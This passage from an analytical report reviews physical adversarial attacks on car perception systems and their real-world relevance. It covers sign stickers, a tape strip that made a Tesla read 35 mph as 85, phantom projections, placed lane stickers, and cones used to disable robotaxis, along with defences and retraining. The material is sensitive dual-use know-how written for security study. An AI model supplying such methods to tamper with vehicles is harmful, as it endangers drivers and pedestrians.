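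The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and these worked on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed a demanding selection, and the 40% figure also depends on the scoring. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car reported the wrong speed limit they had chosen, or if its recognition system froze for about a minute. They counted no reaction as a failure, although making a car miss a speed limit is a successful hiding attack.

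The security company McAfee achieved a similar result in 2020 with stickers designed against its own classifier. When its researchers put them on a 35 mph sign, a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph. The car used a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. The car still read 85, and many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

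If the driver double-tapped a lever, the cruise control adopted the camera's misread limit and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. In the demonstration, the driver braked at about 50 mph.

The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team behind the demonstration ran 125 tests on a Model X over four days, using various stickers. It tried the single strip of tape 43 times, and the camera read 85 mph in 25 of those trials (58%). With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%.

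### False lane lines and phantom objects

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a Tesla Model S with the driver-assistance computer known as hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers broke into this computer, which let them feed it altered images and read the neural network's outputs. They could stop the system from detecting a lane line, but on a real road this took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. They concluded that the lane recognition was hard to attack in this way, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

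The researchers then tried to make the car detect a lane line where there was none. They put a few small stickers on the road at a junction, and the car took them for the continuation of its lane and steered towards the oncoming lane. They do not report how many trials they ran. A network that has learned to complete damaged lines may also complete lines that do not exist, so training against one kind of attack can leave a car open to the opposite kind.

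The researchers also fooled the car's automatic wipers, which used a camera and a separate neural network to detect rain. Barely visible changes to a digital image raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test on the car took at least a second, which ruled out attack methods that need huge numbers of queries. In a physical test, a pattern shown on a television in front of the windscreen started the wipers.

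In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used pictures of ordinary objects instead of computed patterns. They tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance system, and a Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5 and hardware 3. The Mobileye issued false notifications when they projected a road sign, and the Tesla braked when they projected a pedestrian onto the road.

In a follow-up, *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to simulate a hacked billboard. A Model X on Autopilot stopped in the road. The researchers do not say how many times they ran the test.

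An even shorter appearance may be enough, though accounts differ on how short. Nassi and colleagues say that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* gives 125 milliseconds as the threshold for the Mobileye system and 400 for the Tesla. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and 7 metres in 400. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures at least three frames in 125 milliseconds, which would be enough for a tracker with requirements as loose as Autoware's.

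The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a flat image as a solid obstacle. Nassi and colleagues attribute this to a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on what the camera detects even when the other sensors find nothing. This policy protects against attacks that hide real objects from the other sensors, but makes the camera easier to fool with objects that aren't there. The researchers' defence uses four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests it recognised 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real object.

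### How manufacturers responded

Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that the lane attack was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. It dismissed the wiper attack, saying that drivers do not encounter televisions in front of their windscreens. The laboratory had also steered the car with a gamepad by exploiting software flaws, and Tesla replied that updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability.

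According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla judged the report ineligible for its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. But the South China Morning Post quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in September and October 2019. Both showed interest, but neither announced plans to change the cars already on the road. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's argument that the tape could fool human drivers too, and that the system was meant to assist a driver rather than replace one. Mobileye added that autonomous vehicles would use maps and other data as well as cameras. Nassi and colleagues kept both companies informed by email over several months.

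The argument that a driver can intervene is reasonable for the tape attack, because a car takes several seconds to accelerate from 35 to 85 mph and most drivers would notice. The argument is weaker for attacks on steering or braking. In simulation, the road patch steered a car running Openpilot out of its lane before a typical driver would have reacted. A car that brakes without warning may be hit from behind before its driver can respond.

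Most of these products are no longer in new cars. Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016 and has since replaced hardware 2.5 and hardware 3. McAfee tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera and could not fool it with the tape, though it describes this testing as very limited. But older cars stay on the road for many years. McAfee said over 40 million vehicles had Mobileye cameras, but not how many had the vulnerable version.

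### Three published attacks on four newer cars

Each of the early demonstrations covered only one or two products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested existing attacks under the same conditions on four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, they call the cars C1 to C4 and list the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, one of which they did not test. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

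Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests: RP2, by the team behind the 2017 stop-sign stickers; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing*; and FTE, published in 2022. No code was available, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the published results), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

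The researchers computed each attack against two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed patterns for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Testing these on five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a driver approached the sign three times from about 50 metres away, at the site's limit of 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

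Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the average in the original papers was 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. FTE never worked, although its inventors had reported the highest rate of the three attacks, 89.8%, and had demonstrated it on an unnamed production car.

The two successful attacks, RP2 computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLOv5, both hid the stop sign from C2. When the researchers swapped the substitute models, both attacks failed in every run. No attack hid the speed limit sign from the same car. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the stop-sign function to avoid false alarms or may be using an older type of network, but they could not check either explanation.

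The 6.67% average is the success rate for an attacker who tries a random one of these attacks on a random car and sign from the test. An attacker who wants to fool a C2 can do much better by renting one, trying all six stop-sign patterns in an afternoon and keeping the two that work. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular car model.

The researchers reported their results to all four manufacturers before publication and agreed not to name the cars. They do not say whether C2's manufacturer has changed its software.

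### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that C2, C3 and C4 store a sign's type and location until the car has passed it, however long that takes, whereas trackers usually discard an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. This difference may explain some of the failures.

The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did, even after 20 seconds.

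With such a memory, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 30 metres away and approaches at 30 mph, which gives it about 2.2 seconds. If it needs a quarter of a second to store a sign, it has about nine chances. If the attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chances of success over the whole approach are

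hiding: p⁹

appearing: 1 − (1 − p)⁹

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in a billion | 61% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 39% | almost always |
| 99% | 91% | almost always |

An attacker needs a success rate of about 93% at each moment to have an even chance of hiding the sign, but only 7% to have an even chance of making a false sign appear.

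The assumption of independence exaggerates the difference between hiding and appearing attacks, because real misses cluster. If all nine moments always had the same outcome, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability p, the success rate at each moment. An attack with a 50% success rate at each moment could therefore hide a sign on between 0.2% of approaches, if the moments are independent, and 50%, if they always have the same outcome.

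Wang and colleagues did not test whether the car's memory keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with later ones. This matters for attacks that make the car mistake one sign for another, such as the tape on the 35 mph sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, a speed-limit attack has to work when the car is closest to the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at the greatest distance, where the sign is smallest in the image.

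Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because C1 has no such memory and still resisted all six. C2, the only car fooled, does have it. The cars' networks may differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for most patterns to transfer.

### Published success rates, recalculated

Researchers usually report an attack's average success over a range of distances. Wang and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average is 50%, but on a car with sign memory it would never hide a sign and would always make a false one appear. They propose two measures that take memory into account:

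SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

SysHA applies to hiding attacks and SysAA to appearing attacks. In both, d is the distance at which the detector first recognises an unaltered sign, n is the number of equal stretches that make up this distance, and fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack succeeds. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign. It therefore has d/(v·t) chances to store the sign, and the exponent is the number of chances per stretch. If fᵢ is the same in every stretch and the car has nine chances, the formulas reduce to the two above.

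The researchers reprinted the three hiding attacks, measured how well they worked on stop signs outdoors, and calculated both the usual average and SysHA. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The last two columns are averages over six detectors the attackers had not used.

| Attack | Known detector, usual average | Known detector, SysHA | Unfamiliar detectors, usual average | Unfamiliar detectors, SysHA |
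|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even if the attacker knew everything about the detector, RP2 and FTE would rarely hide a sign from a car that stores the signs it detects. RP2 worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and failing over one part of the approach is enough to let the car store the sign. But 5 to 10 metres is less than the braking distance at 30 mph, and SysHA measures whether the car eventually displays the sign, not whether it could act on it in time.

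The results also depend heavily on the storage time, which the experiments showed only to be at most one second. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 15% if the storage time is one second and 0.05% if it is a quarter of a second. The 6.6% in the table is an average over a range of guessed storage times.

Appearing attacks look much more dangerous by the new measure, which takes memory into account. When the attacker knew the detector, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack by the usual average. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On unfamiliar detectors, those rates were 64.2% and 12.4%. Refinements to appearing attacks also add less once memory is included. One published technique raised the usual average by 22 percentage points, but raised SysAA, the success rate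 with memory included, only from 98.2% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues note that the average SysHA on unfamiliar detectors, 12.6%, is close to the low success rate on the real cars, and conclude that memory may be a major factor. The similarity is weak evidence for this, given the guesses about storage time and the result for C1. Their most worrying prediction is based on calculation, because they did not test appearing attacks on the four cars.

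### Three runs at 5 mph

At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gave the car many chances to detect the sign, that the outcome never varied between runs, and that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. Both points are fair, but an attack that works in one run in five could easily have gone unnoticed.

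The low speed probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, which gives it 54 quarter-second chances to detect the sign, compared with nine at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds in 90% of these intervals would hide the sign on 39% of approaches at 30 mph but on only 0.3% at 5 mph. The two successes on C2 are therefore more impressive, because those patterns must have worked almost continuously, though motion blur might weaken them at higher speeds.

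The researchers computed all the patterns against public detectors and did not change them in response to what the cars displayed. McAfee's team did make such changes, and its final attack was simpler and harder to notice than its first. An attacker who tested dozens of variations on one car might find a pattern that works on C1, C3 or C4 as well.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by the five brands they list, including one brand they did not test and models that may use different cameras or software. The true share could be much smaller, so "at least" is unjustified.

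All the products in these tests were driver-assistance systems, and in the four-car study a successful attack only kept a symbol from appearing on the dashboard. The temporary signs were not on any map, so map data could not correct the error. A driverless taxi has no driver to notice a missed stop sign, but it may have LiDAR, radar and a detailed map in addition to its cameras. Neither the two successes nor the 28 failures would necessarily carry over to such a vehicle.

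## What records from public roads show

Researchers carried out every attack on a production car described so far. There appears to be no published report of anyone else using a computed adversarial pattern, or a laser or radio signal aimed at a sensor, against a car in service. Ruling out such a case would require reading the free-text accounts that companies file with US regulators after crashes. People do interfere with driverless taxis, but they do it by placing traffic cones, throwing eggs or standing in the way.

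### A stop sign on a T-shirt

The closest known case comes from Arizona, where Jason Carr, who makes online videos, wore a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign and Waymo robotaxis stopped for him. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the case.

In the trials Carscoops describes, Carr first stepped out from behind parked cars, and viewers objected that the car might have stopped because a person was walking into traffic. He then showed the shirt from the pavement, and a car stopped again. At night the shirt worked only some of the time, perhaps because cloth reflects less light than a real sign. Carr suspects that the software classified him as a road worker holding up a stop sign, in which case stopping was sensible.

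This was an appearing attack that used an ordinary picture, like the phantom road signs of Nassi and colleagues. The evidence is weak because it comes from Carr's own videos, with no count of the cars that drove past and no comparison with a plain shirt worn in the same place.

### Cones, eggs and people in the road

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an activist group opposed to the expansion of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, published a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi. The group asked people to make sure the car was empty before placing a cone on it. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, quotes a Cruise spokesperson who said the pranks had little effect on the fleet.

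*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls his Toyota in front of Waymo cars, traps them with cones and throws eggs at them. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports about 30 incidents since Waymo began its service there in September 2026. The incidents have cost the company roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it found no damage, and therefore no crime.

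Other people have used no equipment. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who kept a car from moving by standing in front of it. People set Waymo cars on fire during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025 (de Guzman and Sutherland, Time, 2025).

In most of these cases the car's perception worked. The Denver cars stay put because they recognise the cones and treat the area as closed, and the San Francisco car stopped because it detected a person. These attackers exploit the requirement to stop for people and closed areas, which a designer cannot safely remove. Adversarial training would not help, because the software already labels the cones and the person correctly.

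### Failures with no attacker

Driverless cars also misread roads that nobody has tampered with. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice from Waymo to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers the software on 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo said this could happen because the software might fail to recognise the zone, which is a perception error, or might put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error.

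The first cases were in Phoenix in April 2026, when Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said these seven cars had prioritised hazards wrongly, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving, and by 29 June it had updated the software on every car capable of driverless operation. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one.

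The problem came back about four months later, on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, the second halt that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

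The table also includes two failures away from freeways. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Cause Community Disruption and Service Failure in California* (OECD, 2025) covers the power cut, and *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes the firework.

| Date and place | What happened | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, San Francisco | A power cut left Waymo cars stalled in traffic | Not stated |
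| April 2026, Phoenix | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs six times | Perception |
| 18 May 2026, Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Perception, planning or both |
| 4 July 2026, San Francisco | A car drove over an exploding firework with two passengers inside | Not stated |
| 5 November 2026, Highway 101 | Three cars entered a construction closure | Not stated |
| Autumn 2026, Highway 280 | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic | Not stated, probably planning |

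A car that tries to overtake other vehicles has normally detected them, so the attempt to pass the police was probably a planning error. Public accounts rarely give enough detail to distinguish perception errors from planning errors. The construction-zone recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and earlier ones concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. A car that drives into a flood, for example, may have failed to detect the water, or may have detected it and judged the road passable.

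A car that fails to recognise a closure sign behaves as it would if an attacker had hidden the sign. The incidents came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so a pattern that fools one of them could fool the others.

### What a crash report can record

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, which publishes the data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the 137 fields in the version of the report used until mid-2025. They cover the weather, lighting, road surface and missing lane markings, but none records whether someone interfered with the car. A company that suspected an attack could mention it only in the narrative, which could be up to 4,000 characters long. The company could also ask NHTSA to keep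 parts of the narrative confidential. NHTSA has since reduced the number of fields, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

Most attacks would not lead to a report, because NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts an event as a crash only if it involves a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. If a robotaxi stops for a T-shirt, or runs a stop sign with a patch on it and hits nothing, that is not a crash under the order.

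Crash-reporting rules are looser for driver assistance than for driverless cars. If a Level 2 car brakes for a phantom stop sign and the car behind runs into it, the manufacturer has to report the crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For a driverless car, property damage above $1,000 is enough to require a report.

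NHTSA can also investigate incidents without a crash, and the freeway incidents became public through the recall, the California regulator and a driver's video. An attack could become public the same way, but someone would first have to notice the adversarial pattern and suspect it caused the error. If a vandal had since peeled off a sticker, the car's data would show only a missed sign, which looks like an ordinary perception error.

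### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Although the company did the analysis itself, a difference this large over so many miles is good evidence that the cars are safer than people in ordinary traffic.

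It is not evidence of resistance to attack. The overall crash rate c is a weighted average:

c = (1 − a) · c₀ + a · c₁

Here c is the overall crash rate, a is the share of miles driven under attack, c₀ is the crash rate without an attack and c₁ is the rate with one. If a is close to zero, c is almost equal to c₀ for any plausible value of c₁. So if nobody puts up adversarial patches, a fleet's crash record doesn't show whether patches would fool its cars.

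Suppose an attacked mile is 1,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary mile with a human driver. By the same formula, attacks would have to affect about one mile in 1,200 to cancel Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. Waymo currently drives 4 million miles a week, so more than 3,000 of them would have to be attacked. Rare attacks would barely change the fleet's average risk, although each one could still injure someone.

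Injury figures also omit some serious failures. The three cars on Highway 101 hit nothing and hurt nobody, but California considered the incident serious enough to help justify a ban.

### Zero attacks in 270 million miles

If nobody has reported an attack in n miles, statistics can still put an upper limit on how often attacks happen. Suppose they occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

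λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

With no attacks recorded in 270 million miles, the upper bound on the attack rate is about one per 90 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in about 22 weeks, so a record with no attacks is compatible with a rate of roughly two a year.

This assumes that someone recognises and reports every attack. If only a share q of attacks is reported, the bound rises to 3/(q · n).

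| Share of attacks recognised and reported | Upper bound | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One per 90 million miles | One every 22 weeks |
| 10% | One per 9 million miles | One every 2 weeks |
| 1% | One per 900,000 miles | Four a week |

Nobody knows the value of q, but it could well be in the bottom half of the table, because the reporting rules leave out most attacks that do not cause a crash.

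The calculation also assumes that future attackers will behave like past ones, which the history of the cones gives reason to doubt. Safe Street Rebel's video showed viewers how to stop a robotaxi, so the miles driven before July 2023 were a poor guide to the number of attacks in the weeks that followed. In Denver, one man was apparently responsible for about 30 incidents in three months. The number of attacks depends on how many people know a method and want to use it, which can change much faster than a fleet accumulates miles.

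Even the count of zero depends on the definition of an attack. If Carr's T-shirt counts as one event, the bound becomes 4.7/n, or about one per 57 million miles. But Carr stopped cars on several occasions, and the formula does not account for an attacker who repeats a trick that works.

The bound covers only attacks that happen and have a visible effect. A low count could mean that the cars resist attacks or that almost nobody tries, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

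### Why nobody seems to use adversarial patches

One explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Apruzzese and colleagues argue this about machine learning in general in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with industry and could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their work for a similar conclusion about detecting intruders in computer networks, where the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

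Records from public roads fit this argument well. Protesters who want to stop a robotaxi can use a cone, which is free, requires no knowledge of the car's software and works on a car with LiDAR. A patch that makes a car run a stop sign would endanger strangers, and few people have a reason to do that. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. It classifies some as academic demonstrations without malice, for which it is unclear who would carry out the attack in real life.

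However, an attacker can also find an adversarial pattern by random search, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests, and McAfee found its strip of tape partly by trial and error. Such an attack would be consistent with the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, but it would still fool the car's perception.

The other explanation is that attacks go unnoticed, or that people with the right motive have not yet appeared. The reporting gaps make unnoticed attacks possible but are not evidence that any happened. Hiding attacks are the most likely to escape attention, because a missed sign often has no consequences. An attack that repeatedly stopped cars or caused crashes in one place would be harder to overlook. The first explanation therefore fits the record better so far, but it depends on what attackers want, which can change.

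### A car wrap against roadside cameras

People do have a motive to fool surveillance cameras. Flock sells roadside cameras that read number plates and also identify cars by features such as make, colour and damage. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera recorded the Yaris, but its software apparently did not classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*.

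Swearingen had run about 31 million tests before wrapping the car. According to TechSpot, he told TechCrunch that the demonstration "proved it was effective". A single public test is weak evidence for that, particularly without a count of how often the same camera recognises an ordinary Yaris. He also told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested, but that a pattern that beats one model often fails on several others. This transfer problem limits attacks on production cars.

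Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and raised more than $40,000. People will evidently pay for adversarial patterns that promise to protect their privacy, and far more people want privacy than want a stranger's car to crash.

Flock's cameras are also an easier target than a driverless car. The wrap has to work only while the car passes a fixed camera, and a missed detection does not endanger the wrapped car. On the road, the owner would want other vehicles to detect the car. If a pattern designed for surveillance cameras also worked on driving software, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone might fail to brake for the wrapped car, even though nobody meant to attack that system. LiDAR and radar would still register a solid object.

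## Adversarial training as a routine part of development

Developers of self-driving software have to decide how much to spend on protection against attacks their cars may never have faced. Vehicle cybersecurity rules leave this decision largely to the manufacturer. In the most detailed survey, about half of the testers of such software had tried adversarial inputs on it, and probably fewer had trained networks on them.

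### Who trains on adversarial examples

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test self-driving systems or study how to test them. Of these, 54 had done adversarial testing, and 47 of the 54 used defences such as adversarial training and regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. That figure covers several defences, so at most 47 of the 54 used adversarial training.

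The participants also described how they protect sensors against attacks such as jamming. About 85% compared several sensors and looked for anomalies, 30% used adversarial training, and 18.5% had physical protection such as shields. These percentages don't seem to have the same base. The 85% and 18.5% match 23 and 5 of the 27 participants who tested sensors, but Liao and colleagues describe the 30% as a share of all participants. They also report that researchers make up 59.52% of those who use adversarial training, which fits 25 people out of 42 but no whole number out of 30. Depending on the base, between 8 and 42 participants could be using adversarial training.

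Engineers in companies were apparently about as likely as researchers to use adversarial training. Liao and colleagues conclude that mainly researchers use it, but researchers were no more common among the users than in the whole sample, where 59% of participants worked at research institutes.

To find participants, the team sent 5,200 emails, mostly to contributors to public self-driving software projects. It received 206 replies and kept 90, then added ten people from its own professional contacts. People who publish code and answer a long questionnaire about testing probably care more about attacks than the average engineer does, so the true rates may be lower. The results separate industry from academia but don't distinguish between companies, so they cannot show whether Waymo, Tesla, Mobileye or Baidu trains on adversarial examples.

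None of the 20 participants who worked on end-to-end systems reported white-box testing. Liao and colleagues explain that the inner workings of such systems are not directly accessible, which is true for outsiders. But a company that trains a network has its weights and can compute its gradients. A team that tests only from the outside may overestimate how robust its network is.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners covering machine learning in general, found that how much an organisation defended itself depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to be targeted. If car companies behave the same way, the lack of known attacks on the road gives them little reason to adopt defences such as adversarial training.

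*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none of them start-ups. All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine for building security into ordinary software, though large corporations followed it more formally than small ones. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is more recent, but its researchers say they had too few participants to generalise about industry.

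### Adversarial examples and adversarial traffic

Engineers also use the word "adversarial" for difficult simulated traffic. In these tests, a search algorithm varies the behaviour of other road users until the tested car crashes or nearly crashes. Suppose a van cuts in ahead of the car, with both travelling at 30 mph, and then brakes to a stop. If the car reacts after half a second and brakes equally hard, it needs a gap of at least 6.7 metres to avoid a collision. The algorithm searches for realistic combinations of gap, speed and braking rate that the planner cannot handle.

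Both methods look for a worst case, but they search different things:

adversarial example: max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y)

adversarial traffic: max_τ∈T R(τ)

In the first line, δ is a change to the sensor data, as in the objective for adversarial training. In the second, τ is the behaviour of the other road users, T is the set of behaviours the tester considers plausible, and R measures danger, for instance by how close the car comes to a collision.

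Training a planner with recklessly driven vans may improve its driving near them, but the sign detector remains as easy to fool as before. Many simulated tests do not use the detector at all, because the simulator supplies the planner with every object's position. A company can therefore truthfully report extensive adversarial testing without having tested an adversarial patch.

This ambiguity also affects the survey. Liao and colleagues give the figure of 54 in a passage about attacks on neural networks, so most participants probably meant altered inputs. But elsewhere they describe language models that generate "adversarial corner cases", which are unusual traffic situations, and some participants may have meant those.

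Training on naturally damaged inputs, such as the worn lane lines that Tesla may have used, differs from adversarial training because the damage is not chosen to make the network fail. It may still make the network harder to attack.

### A retraining cycle

Published experiments suggest how a developer could make adversarial training routine. The cycle below combines their lessons and is not any one company's procedure.

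| Step | Main choice | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the physical threats | Which stickers, lights, lasers and objects to include | Each threat needs its own attacks and tests | An incident matches nothing on the list |
| Generate attacks | A stored set, or new attacks on the current network | With seven attack steps, eight times the computation of ordinary training | A fresh attack works far better than those used in training |
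| Retrain | The share of attacked images in the training data | Some accuracy on clean images | Earlier attacks start to work again |
| Test on held-back attacks and clean driving data | Which attack methods to hold back | Developers cannot train on those methods | Scores are good on familiar attacks and poor on others |
| Run closed-loop tests | Simulator or test track, and how many runs | Thousands of runs | The detector improves but the car still runs signs, or brakes for nothing |
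| Release | All cars at once, or a few first | Slower updates, and possibly new approval checks | The new version misses more signs than the old one |
| Monitor, then repeat | Which errors to record | Data storage, staff and false alarms | Several cars miss the same sign on the same day |

Training against a stored set of patches takes little computation, but the network may learn to resist only those patches. Computing new attacks against each version of the network avoids this but takes time. Lyu and colleagues needed 20 hours to compute their camouflage. Recomputing it after each of 100 updates would take 2,000 hours, or almost three months, and full adversarial training updates a network many thousands of times. A developer would have to use a much shorter search during training and save the long one for the final test.

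A network trained to resist this year's patches may lose its resistance to last year's. To detect this loss, a team has to keep every old attack and test each new version against all of them. If the team adds five attacks per round, the tenth version has to be tested against 50, and the ten rounds together require 275 tests. Mixing old attacks into each round's training data should reduce the loss, but it leaves less room for new ones.

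**Clean accuracy.** Suppose a detector finds 99.5% of unaltered signs before retraining and 99.3% afterwards. The difference looks small, but it means 40% more missed signs, and nearly all the signs a car passes are unaltered. The number of test signs needed to detect such a loss is about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Here n is about 23,000 signs for each version, or fewer if both versions see the same images. A test set of 1,000 signs would usually miss the loss.

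A team should hold back whole attack methods from training for use in testing, because two patches made by the same method may share the features that the network has learned to recognise. Zheng and colleagues did this when they retrained three patch defences. A held-back method stops being a fair test once developers have changed the network in response to its results, so the team needs a supply of new ones. Someone with full access to the finished network and its defences should then design an attack against them, because the held-back methods don't test the network against an adaptive attacker.

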